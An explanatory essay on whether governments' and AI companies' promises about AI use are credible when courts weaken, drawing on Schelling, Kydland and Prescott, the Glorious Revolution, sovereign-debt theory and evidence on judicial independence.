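# Can promises about the use of AI be believed when courts and legal norms weaken?

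## What makes a promise believable, and what do courts do for it?

Governments and AI companies make public promises about what they will not do with artificial intelligence. A state may promise not to turn AI on its own citizens, and a company may promise to refuse certain uses of its models whoever the customer is. Economists and political scientists have studied promises like these since the 1950s, mostly in other settings, such as kings who wanted loans or central banks that wanted people to expect low inflation. A promise is a *credible commitment* when others have reason to believe it because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the promisor worse off. Courts impose much of the penalty for breaking promises in countries where judges can rule against the government and officials obey. Where courts lose that power, promises that relied on them need something else to make them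 believable.

The US government recently made a public pledge about how it will use AI. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets AI policy for the military and the intelligence agencies. Among other things, he ordered these agencies not to use American AI to censor speech, build in an ideological slant or spy on people without legal authority. Anyone whose messages and movements the agencies could analyse relies on that order, and so, less directly, does an engineer whose employer sells models to the agencies. Four days later, the privacy group EPIC dismissed the assurances on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

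One example of a company pledge is Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. The refusal led to a dispute in February 2026 that, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), helped bring a specialist argument about autonomy into public debate. The pledge matters to civilians near a battlefield and to soldiers who would fight beside such weapons. Some of Anthropic's staff and customers presumably chose the company partly for the limits it sets on the use of its models.

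None of these people can look inside an intelligence agency or an AI company, so they have to judge from outside whether it will still keep its word when doing so goes against its interests.

### Meaning it and being bound by it

Sincerity may not be enough to make a promise believable, because what the speaker wants now can change. A binding commitment helps by changing what the speaker will want, or be able to do, later. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. If he only says he will pay no more than that, the seller, who knows what the house is worth to him, has no reason to believe him. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party and must forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, a price of $19,000 would cost him $24,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him.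 The seller can then see that he really won't go above $16,000.

The central paradox of a 1956 essay by the American economist Thomas Schelling is that the power to constrain someone else may depend on the power to bind oneself. The essay became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of a famous book on game theory that he had not read. Schelling also acknowledged that such commitments can easily fail. If a buyer bets a third party that he won't pay more than a certain price, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release him from the bet. A contract therefore binds only to the extent that the person who holds it resists being bought off.

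The house buyer binds himself to put pressure on the seller, but a promise can help both sides. Schelling argued that people need promises whenever an agreement leaves someone with a reason to cheat. In his example, a kidnapper who has lost his nerve would like to free his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly swear never to identify him, but neither can find a way to make the oath believable. Companies solve this problem through their legal "right" to be sued, without which nobody would lend to them. In Schelling's words, "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise." Where the law can't enforce a promise, the parties may have to make cheating physically impossible. For example, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use might have to wreck the island.

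The usual explanation for why an honest promisor would want to cheat is *time inconsistency*, in which a promise is worth making today but worth breaking once others have relied on it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams or levees. But once the houses are built, protecting them is the better policy. People foresee this and build, and the army's engineers then put up the levees. Patents raise the same problem, because the promise of a patent encourages people to invent, but once the invention exists, society would do better to let everyone copy it.

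The mathematics behind these examples can be shown with two periods. The government sets a policy in each period, and people act in each partly on what they expect. A government that waits until the second period to choose its later policy takes first-period behaviour as given, because it has already happened. A government that could bind itself at the start would also count the later policy's effect on that earlier behaviour. Kydland and Prescott write this effect as ∂X₁/∂π₂, the response of first-period decisions X₁ to second-period policy π₂. The two governments choose the same policy only if the response is zero or makes no difference to how well things turn out.

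The argument applies even to far-sighted, well-meaning rulers. Kydland and Prescott wrote that policymakers should lose their discretion, but not because they are "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stressed that the problem appears even in a society of identical households with no greedy despot. The committee that awarded Kydland and Prescott the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics saw the problem in a wide range of policy decisions.

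A promise about AI can become harder to keep once people have acted on it. Suppose a government promises not to search citizens' records with AI, and people respond by moving their medical and financial records onto public systems. AI models can now read those records in one place, so a search that would once have taken a thousand clerks costs very little. An emergency or a new minister then gives the government a reason to search, even though the official who made the promise may have been sincere. Similarly, a company may attract staff and customers by pledging to limit how its AI is used, and then a government offers it a very large contract without the limit.

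Kydland and Prescott proposed simple rules, so that everyone would notice a departure, and wanted the rules to be slow to change. They suggested that Congress might legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. This assumes that someone will make the government wait the two years.

### Courts as enforcer

A small piece of arithmetic helps to show how much courts contribute. The rule below is an illustration built from standard reasoning about repeated games, and its numbers are invented. A government keeps its promise if

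G ≤ p[qS + δR/(1−δ)]

where

- G is what the government gains by breaking the promise;
- p is the chance that others detect the breach;
- q is the chance that a court rules against the government and the government obeys;
- S is the penalty the court imposes;
- R is the value of the cooperation the government loses in each later period, because people no longer trust it;
- δ (between 0 and 1) is the weight the government puts on the next period compared with this one.

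The left side is the temptation. On the right, if a breach is detected, the government loses qS in court on average, plus R in every later period. Since each period counts for less than the one before, those later losses add up to δR + δ²R + δ³R + … = δR/(1−δ). The government loses nothing if the breach goes undetected, so p multiplies both the court and later losses. Schelling made the reputational part of this argument in words, saying that many agreements hold only because the future dealings that cheating would destroy are worth more than the momentary gain.

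Set G = 10, S = 10 and R = 4, and vary the rest.

| Situation | p | q | δ | Right side | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong courts | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10.4 | Yes |
| Weak courts | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5.6 | No |
| Weak courts, patient government | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.704 | 10.0 | Just |
| Perfect courts, secret use | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.8 | No |

With strong courts the promise holds, but only narrowly, and it fails once q drops below 0.85. A promise can therefore fail even if courts weaken without collapsing. How much they must weaken depends on the other terms, and a government with less to gain from breaking the promise would keep it under much weaker courts.

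A patient government can make a believable promise even when courts are weak. With q at 0.3, the promise holds again if δ rises to about 0.70, because the government then values future cooperation enough to keep its word. Real governments may not be that patient. One that expects to lose the next election, or believes it is in an emergency, will put little weight on later periods.

Secrecy damages a promise's credibility more than weak courts do. When secrecy lowers p to 0.2, the promise fails even with perfect courts, and δ would have to exceed 0.9 for it to be believable. Judges cannot punish a breach that nobody brings to court, and the public cannot withdraw its trust over a breach it never learns about. Schelling likewise argued that people can pledge their reputation only if both the pledge and the outcome are public.

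The rule assumes that people who relied on a promise can withhold something from the promisor after it is broken, which can make the promise look more believable than it is. A lender can refuse the next loan, but a citizen under surveillance usually cannot leave the country, so R may be close to zero for a surveillance pledge. Setting R = 0 in the strong-courts case lowers the right side to 7.2, which is less than the temptation. Pledges to people with no bargaining power therefore depend most on courts. The rule also treats p and q as separate, but lawsuits are one way hidden conduct comes out, so weaker courts probably lower both.

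### Courts as shield

Courts have a different main job when a company has promised to refuse the government something. The company is tempted to give way largely because of what the government can do to it. The government can take its business elsewhere, as any customer can if it dislikes the terms. It can also engage in *retaliation*, which means punishing the company for keeping a pledge or for criticising the government. Courts can block retaliation, and a company that expects them to do so can keep refusing with less fear of punishment.

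In the same illustrative spirit, a company holds firm if

K + (1−q)P ≤ B

where K is the business it loses by refusing, P is the harm from retaliation and B is what it would cost the company to break its pledge, for instance in departing staff and lost customers. Here q is the chance that a court stops the retaliation and the government obeys. Let K = 2, P = 20 and B = 8. At q = 0.9, holding firm costs 2 + 2 = 4, and the company keeps its word. At q = 0.5 it costs 2 + 10 = 12, and the company gives way. The switch comes at q = 0.7. The company may be exactly as sincere on one side of that line as on the other. A slow court also counts as a weak one here, because a ruling that arrives after a year does not bring back the customers who left in the meantime.

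The shield covers P but not K, so much depends on which losses the law treats as ordinary business. In the June memorandum, which bears on this question, Trump told agency heads to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no supplier should be able to prevent the use of an AI system on which the military depends. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That is a natural reading, although the White House text is less blunt and allows waivers of up to a year.

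If courts accept such terminations as lawful purchasing decisions, harm moves from P to K. In the example, moving 6 of the 20 units makes K = 8 and P = 14. At q = 0.9, the harm from holding firm then rises from 4 to 9.4, which is more than B, so the company gives in even though the courts are as strong as before.

So when courts are weak, a government faces fewer consequences for breaking its own pledge, and a company risks more by refusing to help.

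### What to ask of a promise

Real promises have no stated values for p and q, but we can assess the same things by asking who can revoke the promise, who can see a breach, who can punish one, and whether the punisher depends on the promisor.

The president can revoke the June memorandum alone. Trump used it to rescind the previous one, which President Biden had signed in October 2024. A statute is harder to undo. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee put that requirement into its draft of the annual defence bill in June. If the bill became law, a later administration would need Congress to remove the requirement. A company's management can often rewrite its usage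 policy, which says what customers may not do with its models, without asking anyone.

A breach is hard to see when the promise is vague. Just Security points out that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition, and American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level varies with circumstances. That is a fair reason, but it leaves an outsider with little to check. Looking at the hardware may not help either. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly run an entire mission by themselves, while the operating procedure leaves the decision to attack with a person. Changing that procedure would turn them into autonomous weapons with no visible difference. For such cases, Schelling advised tying the bargain to something observable, even if it is not quite the thing one cares about. The Senate draft partly does this, with required records of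 how a system selected its targets and a repository of failures and near misses.

On punishment, the memorandum includes a clause specifying that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court against the United States. Such clauses are routine in presidential orders and are no sign of bad faith. People can still sue under the Constitution or a statute if either covers their case, but they can't sue under the memorandum itself. In Schelling's terms, the president has therefore withheld the right to sue that would have made the memorandum a promise.

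The remaining condition is that the punisher be independent, which was the weak point in the house buyer's bet. The White House makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties, but they answer to the president who gave the order. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's own testing office make sure that autonomous systems work as intended in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request for this year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

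## How did rulers come to make promises that lenders believed?

On 2 January 1672, Charles II of England stopped repaying most of the money he had borrowed. He wanted to send a fleet against the Dutch, but London's goldsmith bankers, who had already lent him money against the next two years' revenue, refused to lend more. He therefore paid for ships with the money he had set aside to repay them. The Stop of the Exchequer, as the suspension of payments by the royal treasury was known, was supposed to last one year, and the king promised 6% interest in the meantime. It continued indefinitely, and the Crown paid no interest until 1675. The Crown owed about £1.2 million, close to its ordinary revenue for a year, and some of the most prominent bankers went bankrupt.

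The creditors sued the Crown and eventually won, but the judges had no power to raise the money they were owed. The Court of Exchequer found for them in 1692, an appeal court reversed the judgment on a technical point in 1696, and the House of Lords restored it in 1700. But the order for payment covered only tax revenue that Parliament had not assigned to something else, and the House of Commons then assigned all of that revenue to current spending. In 1701 Parliament imposed a settlement that paid 3% a year from December 1705, with no compensation for the interest missed since 1680.

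Some lenders escaped the Stop because Charles kept paying on loans that Parliament had authorised. Cox suggested in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) that later lenders would have remembered this.

### What changed in 1688–89

James II lost the throne to William III and Mary II in the Glorious Revolution of 1688. North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) made the episode the best-known example of credible commitment. They argued that the new constitution let the Crown borrow far more than before because the king could no longer break his promises on his own.

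Earlier Stuart kings had often broken their promises to lenders. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year ended, he paid only the interest and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years. It cut the rate to 8% in 1624 and repaid the principal in 1628. Judges offered little protection, since the king paid them and could dismiss them. James dismissed Chief Justice Coke for ruling against the Crown, and his son Charles I dismissed Chief Justice Crew. A royal court called the Star Chamber could also overturn some judgments that went against the king.

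A king who wanted to borrow again had a reason to treat lenders well, but North and Weingast thought that this reason was often too weak in wartime. A ruler who may lose his throne this year cares little about later loans, so he has the least reason to protect his reputation with lenders when he most wants their money.

The settlement after 1688 gave Parliament sole authority to raise new taxes and the right to audit the Crown's spending, and it limited the Crown's independent income. A king who wanted to change the terms of a loan now needed the consent of Parliament, which represented wealthy people, many of whom would lose from the change. If he defied Parliament, it could refuse him the taxes he needed for his next war.

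Judges became harder for the king to control. They now held office during good behaviour, and removing one took a criminal conviction or a vote of both houses of Parliament. A king could no longer get a favourable ruling by dismissing judges, so people he had made promises to had a better chance of winning in court. The Crown also lost the separate royal courts it had used to get round the ordinary ones.

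A king who broke these rules risked being removed. The English had deposed two kings within fifty years, and the settlement set out the kinds of conduct for which a third might be deposed. Parliament also reduced the temptation to cheat by agreeing to provide enough tax revenue to run the government. This let William fight the major war against France that he wanted.

Parliament could have started cheating lenders itself. North and Weingast argued that it didn't because spending now required the Crown to propose it, the Commons to grant the money and the Lords to assent. Independent courts also limited Parliament, and the Whigs, the commercially minded party then dominant, wanted those courts left alone. From 1694 the government also borrowed through the new Bank of England. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, and the government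 would have lost its main way to borrow more.

The authors reported the following figures.

| Period | Government debt | Interest on new loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | 6–30%, short-term only |
| 1693–95 | £8.4 million (1695) | 14% (1693) |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720–21 | £54.0 million (1720) | 5% (1721) |
| 1730–31 | £51.4 million (1730) | 3% (1731) |

The rates from 1693 onwards are for selected long-term loans. Debt rose from 2–3% of national income to about 40% in nine years. Normally a borrower who suddenly wants much more money has to pay a higher interest rate. Since the rate fell while borrowing grew, North and Weingast concluded that lenders saw much less risk in the government's promises.

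### Did lenders notice the new constitution?

The interest rates are the weaker half of that evidence because they took so long to fall. In *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, Sussman and Yafeh (2006) found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars and instability. British rates also moved with Dutch rates, which an English constitutional change cannot easily explain. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well, and its debt per person stayed below Holland's until around 1780. In an earlier paper, also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, Sussman and Yafeh found that the risk premium, the extra interest lenders charge for the risk of not being repaid, even rose in the decades after 1688. They concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional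 reforms in the short run.

War could have kept interest rates high even if lenders trusted the new constitution. If James II had won back his throne, he would have had little reason to honour debts that Parliament had taken on to keep him out. Lenders in the 1690s therefore had to judge both whether the constitution would survive and whether it would bind the king.

The political scientist David Stasavage emphasises who held power under the constitution. He attributes the eventual fall in interest rates to a stable majority for the Whigs, whose supporters included many of the government's creditors. On this view, a parliament of landowners who resented paying taxes to service the debt might have defaulted legally. Stasavage (2015), in *What we can learn from the early history of sovereign debt*, extended the argument to seven centuries of European history. He found that states had the best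 access to credit when creditors had privileged access to decisions and the taxpayers who repaid the debts had less say, so the arrangements that make a state's promises credible to lenders can be bad for everyone else.

British interest rates alone cannot show whether Stasavage or Sussman and Yafeh are right, because both explanations predict a fall at about the same time. Peace with France came in 1713, and the long period of Whig rule began soon afterwards. Both explanations are hard to reconcile with North and Weingast's, because the constitution had by then been in place for a quarter of a century.

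Cox replied that interest rates are a poor measure of lenders' trust. A high rate makes repayment more expensive and default more tempting, so a wary lender will often limit the size or length of a loan before raising the rate. When distrust is bad enough, nobody lends and there is no rate to observe. From 1600 to 1693, England had no long-term funded debt, which is debt backed by specific revenue. It had £1.2 million by 1695 and £29.6 million by 1715. Tax revenue, which averaged about £1.5 million a year between 1665 and 1685, had also tripled by 1700.

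War increased the demand for loans, but it does not seem to explain the whole change. Charles II had also fought a war, and in the last thirteen years of his reign Parliament authorised loans worth only about 5% of Crown income a year. In the first three years of William and Mary, the figure was 75%. It was still 46% in 1699–1700, after the war had ended.

### How Parliament kept hold of the king

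Cox also doubted that lenders gained much from the threat to depose the king. Overthrowing a monarch is dangerous and costly, so few people would expect Parliament to do it over misspent taxes. He thought that Parliament's real weapon was to grant taxes for only a few months or years at a time. If Parliament can end revenue T in n years, the Crown has permanent revenue P and the discount rate is r, then the threat, as a share of the Crown's annual income, is worth

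T(1 + r)⁻ⁿ / (P + T)

William and Mary's income averaged about £2.9 million a year, of which Cox counted £0.69 million as permanent. The remaining £2.2 million is T. If Parliament could end this revenue in one year and the discount rate is 10%, its threat to do so is worth £2.0 million (2.2/1.1), or 69% of their income. For James II the figure was 7%, because Parliament had granted him most of his revenue for life.

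Even cutting off the king's money was a clumsy penalty, since doing so while troops were in the field might lose the war. Parliament gradually found a smaller one. It held ministers responsible for the advice they gave the king and could force them out of office by threatening to withhold funds. Parliament could use this penalty with little harm to itself, so ministers had reason to expect it.

In *Marketing Sovereign Promises* (2016), Cox argued that a veto over changes to old promises isn't enough, because a ruler can devalue them without changing their terms, by issuing more. James I sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number. He then sold more, and by 1622 the price had dropped to £220. Early buyers kept their titles, but these were no longer scarce. To prevent this, Parliament needed a monopoly over issuing the state's promises as well as a say in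 revising them. It gradually gained that monopoly over public debt after the Glorious Revolution, as it became unconstitutional for the king to borrow without ministers answerable to Parliament.

Cox expressed the price of a promise as

E(V) = P·E(Vr) + (1 − P)·E(VM)

Here P is the chance that the government will be unable to revise the promise on its own. E(Vr) is what the buyer expects to receive if the government is bound in this way, and E(VM) is what the buyer expects if the government is free to do as it likes. The equation helps explain how interest rates could stay high after the Revolution. In *Sovereign credibility and public revenue*, a draft of the book's first chapter, Cox argued that Parliament's debts were credible almost at once, but that many were backed by too little tax revenue or ranked behind other debts for payment.

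In a hypothetical example, a buyer expects to receive 90 from a bound government and 20 from an unbound one. Raising P from 0.3 to 0.9 then raises the price from 41 to 83. But if Parliament provides so little tax that even a bound government will pay only 50, the price is just 47 when P is 0.9. Lenders may therefore demand a high return even when they are almost sure that the king cannot cheat them.

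On this account, the constitution did bind the king, but the critics are still right about a lot. A lender who went unpaid because Parliament voted too little tax was no better off than one the king robbed. Parliament deliberately withheld long-term taxes until it controlled how the Crown spent its money, so lenders had to wait for that struggle to end.

The Revolution also seems to have done less for private property than North and Weingast believed. They expected safer property rights to lower the return investors required. *Marketing Sovereign Promises* recounts that the economist Gregory Clark examined charities' land, houses and other assets from 1540 to 1837 and concluded that for most private investors "nothing special happened in 1688". The economist Stephen Quinn found in a London banker's accounts that interest rates on private debt seemed to rise. Cox argues that there was little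 left to gain because English law had protected landed property long before the Revolution. London's financial markets were also developing before the Revolution. Sussman, in *Financial Developments in London* (2022), credited modest changes in the seventeenth century with helping to lower the cost of capital there.

North and Weingast's claim survives only in a narrower form. The Revolution, and the rules that Parliament added over the next two decades, allowed the state to raise far more money and to borrow for much longer. Borrowing did not quickly become cheap, however, and peace and a friendly majority probably explain much of what North and Weingast credited to the constitution. Some modern evidence supports them. Beaulieu, Cox and Saiegh (2012), in *Sovereign Debt and Regime Type*, found that democracies have better access to international bond markets than economically similar autocracies,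 and get better credit ratings once they borrow there.

### Can reputation support a loan by itself?

No parliament can punish a country that borrows from foreigners, as England's could punish its king. In 1981 the economists Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz showed how such loans might work without any court. A country's income goes up and down, so it gains from borrowing in bad years and repaying in good ones. If lenders will refuse new loans to any country that defaults, the country repays as long as future access to credit is worth more to it than the money it could keep by defaulting. The value of that access is the term δR/(1−δ) from the previous section, and qS is zero.

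In *Sovereign Debt*, a 1988 working paper published in 1989, Bulow and Rogoff set out to prove that this cannot work for a small country that can still save abroad. A country whose harvests alternate between bad and good illustrates their reasoning. At an interest rate of 10%, it borrows 100 in each bad year and repays 110 in each good year.

Now suppose the country defaults in a good year. It keeps the 110 it owed and puts 90.9 of it in a foreign bank, where the deposit grows to 100 by the following bad year. The country then withdraws the 100 and lives exactly as well as it would have with a loan. In the next good year it deposits another 90.9, whereas a borrower would have had to repay 110.

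| | Keeps borrowing | Defaults and saves |
|---|---|---|
| Good year | Pays 110 | Deposits 90.9, keeps 19.1 |
| Bad year | Receives 100 | Receives 100 |

The defaulter is 19.1 better off in every good year and no worse off in any bad one. Losing access to credit therefore does it no harm, and lenders who understand this won't make the first loan.

Real harvests don't alternate so neatly, and a country might have two bad years in a row before it has saved enough. Bulow and Rogoff dealt with this by letting the country buy insurance and pay in advance. If there is a 50% chance of a bad harvest next year, a policy that pays 100 in that event costs 50/1.1, or about 45.5, today. The insurer doesn't need to trust the country, because the country has already paid, and the courts in the insurer's own country make the insurer pay what it owes.

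The general proof starts from the moment when the country's debt is largest relative to the value of all its future output. From then on, the country can use the money it would have paid its lenders to buy a series of these prepaid contracts. If the debt at that moment equals a share k of that value, the country can match what the loan gave it and still have at least a share k of its output left over in every later period. It will therefore default unless k is zero, in which case it had no such debt to begin with.

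This result does not hold when lenders can impose direct penalties. If they can seize a defaulter's foreign bank account or block its trade, the plan to default and save no longer works. Bulow and Rogoff showed that a country can then borrow up to the present value of the expected penalties, and that a good repayment record does not raise this limit. They thought that loans to poor countries rested on the legal and political rights that creditors have in their own countries. On this view, lending still depends on courts, but they are the lenders' courts, which the borrowing government does not control.

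The paper acknowledges limits to its proof. The proof assumes that lenders compete and that foreign investments can come close to matching the country's risks. It doesn't directly cover a government that can hide how much it invests, since a default might then reveal bad news and raise the price of insurance. A default might also damage the country's reputation in other dealings, for example by setting off a trade war. The threat of losing trade then supports the loan, and the amount lenders will risk depends on how much that trade is worth.

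The historical evidence looks more favourable to reputation. In *The Puzzle of Cooperation in International Debt*, the political scientist Michael Tomz (2007) drew on three centuries of lending and found strong support for the view that reputations guide both loans and repayment. He found surprisingly little evidence that creditors got their money by threatening military force, imposing trade sanctions or colluding to deny defaulters new loans. This chapter opens his book *Reputation and International Cooperation*, which explains how investors treat new borrowers and how a country's standing changes when it acts against their expectations. Cox used this idea to argue that the cost of England's new long-term debt fell from 13.5% in 1694 to 8.5% by 1699 because investors charged an unfamiliar borrower extra until they had seen it pay.

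Penalties may still matter even if they are rarely seen, because a threat that works seldom has to be carried out. But governments have defaulted many times, and if creditors relied on force or sanctions, we would expect them to have used these more often. There is also evidence against reputation as the explanation. Bulow and Rogoff cited historical studies that found little connection between a country's past repayment and its later access to credit. In *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, Grossman and Van Huyck offered a possible explanation for why countries could borrow again soon after defaulting. Defaults are usually partial and usually come in visibly bad times, so lenders may excuse them while still treating outright repudiation as a breach.

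The punishment for default could also come from inside the country. Gennaioli, Martin and Rossi observed that foreign sanctions are rare and that defaulting governments are shut out of markets only briefly. They pointed to recent work arguing that default must therefore do serious damage at home. A government that has little to fear from foreign bondholders may still need its own banks and firms.

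Reputation probably supports some lending, but it is a weak restraint on a ruler who can get the same benefits elsewhere. According to North and Weingast, for example, Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun lending on a larger scale. Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars, a religious order that had served as his bankers, in similar circumstances.

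In a 2015 article, also called *Marketing Sovereign Promises*, Cox argued that changes in the power of promise-holders, such as lenders, to punish the king cannot explain the jumps in English revenue. But his account depends on Parliament's power to withhold money and remove ministers. Lenders did not need to punish the king themselves if Parliament could do it and had reason to.

Formal rules alone had achieved much less, because they bind a ruler only when someone the ruler needs is able and willing to punish a breach. English judges had declared royal monopolies illegal at the start of the seventeenth century, and Parliament banned most of them by statute in 1624. The Stuarts evaded both the ruling and the statute for as long as they could manage without Parliament's money. After 1688 the Crown could not manage without it, yet the goldsmiths whose loans Charles II had stopped repaying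 in 1672 still had to accept a poor settlement. They had won in the country's highest court, but Charles had spent their money long ago and Parliament was now borrowing from new lenders.

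## What do independent courts add, and how can one tell that they are weakening?

Judges don't command troops or collect taxes, so a ruling against the government takes effect only if officials carry it out. Many governments obey such rulings, even on matters they care about. Economists and political scientists disagree about why, and therefore about what would make a government stop obeying.

### Why would a government obey its judges?

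In 1975 the economist William Landes and the legal scholar Richard Posner argued that independent judges make political bargains last. An industry lobbying for a subsidy will offer politicians more if it expects the law to survive the next election. At an interest rate of 10%, a subsidy of 10 a year is worth 17 today if it lasts two years and 85 if it lasts twenty. Repealing a law takes time and votes, but judges who took orders from the current legislature could undo it quietly by reinterpreting it. Judges who ignore the current legislature's wishes enforce the law as passed. Politicians lose some control over old laws, but the new laws they pass are worth more to their supporters.

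On this account, a government has less need for independent judges when it rewards its supporters in ways it can later withdraw, such as decrees and contracts. It may even prefer supporters who have to stay in its favour. The theory better explains why courts protect organised groups than why they protect dissidents or prisoners, who had nothing to bargain with.

The legal scholar Matthew Stephenson offered a different explanation in 2003, which starts from the fact that parties lose elections. A party that overrides the courts today gets its way, but it will have no courts to protect it when its rivals take over. A simplified version of his argument, with invented numbers, shows when parties will hold back. A party in office leaves the courts alone if

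g ≤ [δ/(1−δ)] × [(1−w)ℓ − wg]

where g is what it gains in each period in office by overriding judges, ℓ is what it loses in each period when its rivals govern without them, w is its chance of holding office in any later period, and δ is again the weight it puts on the next period. The left side is today's gain. The right side is what the party can expect to lose later if neither side ever respects the courts again.

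Let g = 2, ℓ = 6 and δ = 0.8. With evenly matched parties (w = 0.5), the right side is 8, and the courts survive. If one party expects to hold office 70% of the time, the right side drops to 1.6 and that party overrides the courts; the switch comes at about 69%. If judges block so much that g rises to 5, the courts are overridden even when the parties are evenly matched. If losses weigh no more than gains (ℓ = g), the right side is zero at even odds, so the courts' survival also requires parties to be averse to risk. Stephenson therefore predicted that independence would last where elections are competitive, judges are moderate, and parties are cautious and care about the future.

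In 1997 the political scientist Barry Weingast, who had written with North about the Glorious Revolution, asked how citizens could punish a ruler who breaks the rules. In his model, a ruler can survive opposition from one group of citizens but not from two. Suppose the victims lose 3 from a breach and 1 from resisting, and the ruler backs down only if both groups resist. The victims will resist only if they think the chance of the other group joining them is more than one in three. The other group has lost nothing so far, and the ruler can offer it a share of the spoils, so it will join only if it sees the breach as a threat to itself too.

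Weingast's solution was a limit that both groups recognise in advance, such as a constitution. A court can help by announcing publicly that the ruler has crossed the limit, so that each group knows the other has heard it too. This stops working once one group thinks the judges favour the other. Obedience to the limit could then collapse quickly, because each group's willingness to resist depends on what it expects the other to do.

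### What were secure judges worth in England?

The settlement after 1688 changed so many things at once that it is hard to tell what the judges contributed. Klerman and Mahoney (2003), in *The Value of Judicial Independence*, tried to isolate their effect using share prices. The Bill of Rights of 1689 did not protect judges' jobs, because a committee had struck out the clause that would have done so. William III appointed judges "during good behaviour", but he could have gone back to appointing them at his pleasure, and he opposed bills that would have prevented this. On 11 March 1701 the House of Commons unexpectedly added secure tenure for judges to the Act of Settlement, a bill on the royal succession that William badly wanted.

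Klerman and Mahoney built an index from the daily prices of the few companies that traded in London, including the Bank of England and the East India companies. They treated the average daily return over the previous 100 days as normal and measured how far returns departed from it around each event. In the three days around 11 March, shares rose 9.05% relative to normal. The king's allies tried to delete the clause on 10 May, and shares fell 9.24% relative to normal over three days. Both results are significant at the 1% level.

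These are large movements. If a share pays a steady dividend D, investors want a return r, and each year there is a chance h that they lose everything, the share's price is roughly D/(r + h). A 9% rise then means that r + h fell from, say, 10% to 9.2%. Investors would have had to believe that one clause, which was not yet law, had cut h by almost a percentage point.

The clause may not have caused all of this. The Commons drafted other limits on the Crown at the same time, and the threat of war with France made prices swing widely from mid-March. The May result also depends on a debatable reading of events. On that day the Commons made judges harder to remove by requiring a vote of both houses instead of one. Klerman and Mahoney classed this as bad news for judicial independence because the king's supporters had proposed it, though the change itself looks like good news.

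Later reforms had weaker effects. Parliament raised judges' salaries in 1759, 1779 and 1799, and in 1761 it let them stay in office when a monarch died. Klerman and Mahoney could compare London prices for three of these events with those of the same shares in Amsterdam, which news from London took about three days to reach. Prices rose each time, but no single rise was statistically significant. The published version, Klerman (2005), *The Value of Judicial Independence*, reports the same pattern. Investors seem to have cared much less about these later improvements than about whether the king could sack judges.

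Share prices show what investors expected of secure judges, but not how those judges behaved. *Judicial Tenure and the Slowing of Legal Development in England, 1600-1800* (Murrell, 2017) examined their work using nearly 400,000 citations to earlier cases. Secure and insecure judges served side by side for much of the period, sometimes on the same court, so Murrell could compare them while allowing for differences between courts and years. A court whose associate judges all had secure tenure received 288 fewer citations a year (nearly nine-tenths of a standard deviation) than one whose associate judges the king could all dismiss at will. The gap remained when he counted only citations by other courts, or only those made after 1830. The published article, *Did the Independence of Judges Reduce Legal Development in England, 1600-1800?*, found a smaller positive effect for chief judges, but the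 effect of giving all the judges secure tenure was still large and negative.

Murrell suggested that insecure judges worked harder to impress the legal profession, whose esteem was their best protection against an angry king. His result is a serious objection to the claim that secure tenure improves everything judges do. It is weaker evidence about whether secure judges make a government's promises believable. Lawyers cite a decision because it settles a new question, while a lender mostly wants a judge who will enforce an old contract against the Crown. A judge who reliably enforces such contracts for twenty years may write few decisions that later courts cite.

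### Independence on paper and in practice

Even after 1701, the law was a poor guide to how independent English judges were. The royal household controlled their pay until late in the eighteenth century. But Coke had earlier defied James I repeatedly, even though the king could dismiss him.

In 2003 the economists Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt measured judicial independence across countries, both on paper and in practice. They scored independence on paper from legal provisions such as judges' terms of office and who appoints them. They scored *de facto judicial independence*, the degree to which courts in practice decide against the government and are obeyed, from evidence such as how long top judges actually served, whether governments removed them early, and whether other branches carried out their rulings. In a sample of 57 countries, independence in practice was associated with faster economic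 growth, while independence on paper was not. The direction of cause is uncertain, since growth may also make governments more willing to leave judges alone. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge the independence of courts by a country's constitution.

Hungary's government weakened the courts without openly breaking the rules on tenure. The Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to rewrite the constitution alone. It then lowered judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, which forced out about a tenth of them, including many court presidents. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that this was unlawful age discrimination. Hungary offered the judges reinstatement or compensation, but by then others held many of the senior posts.

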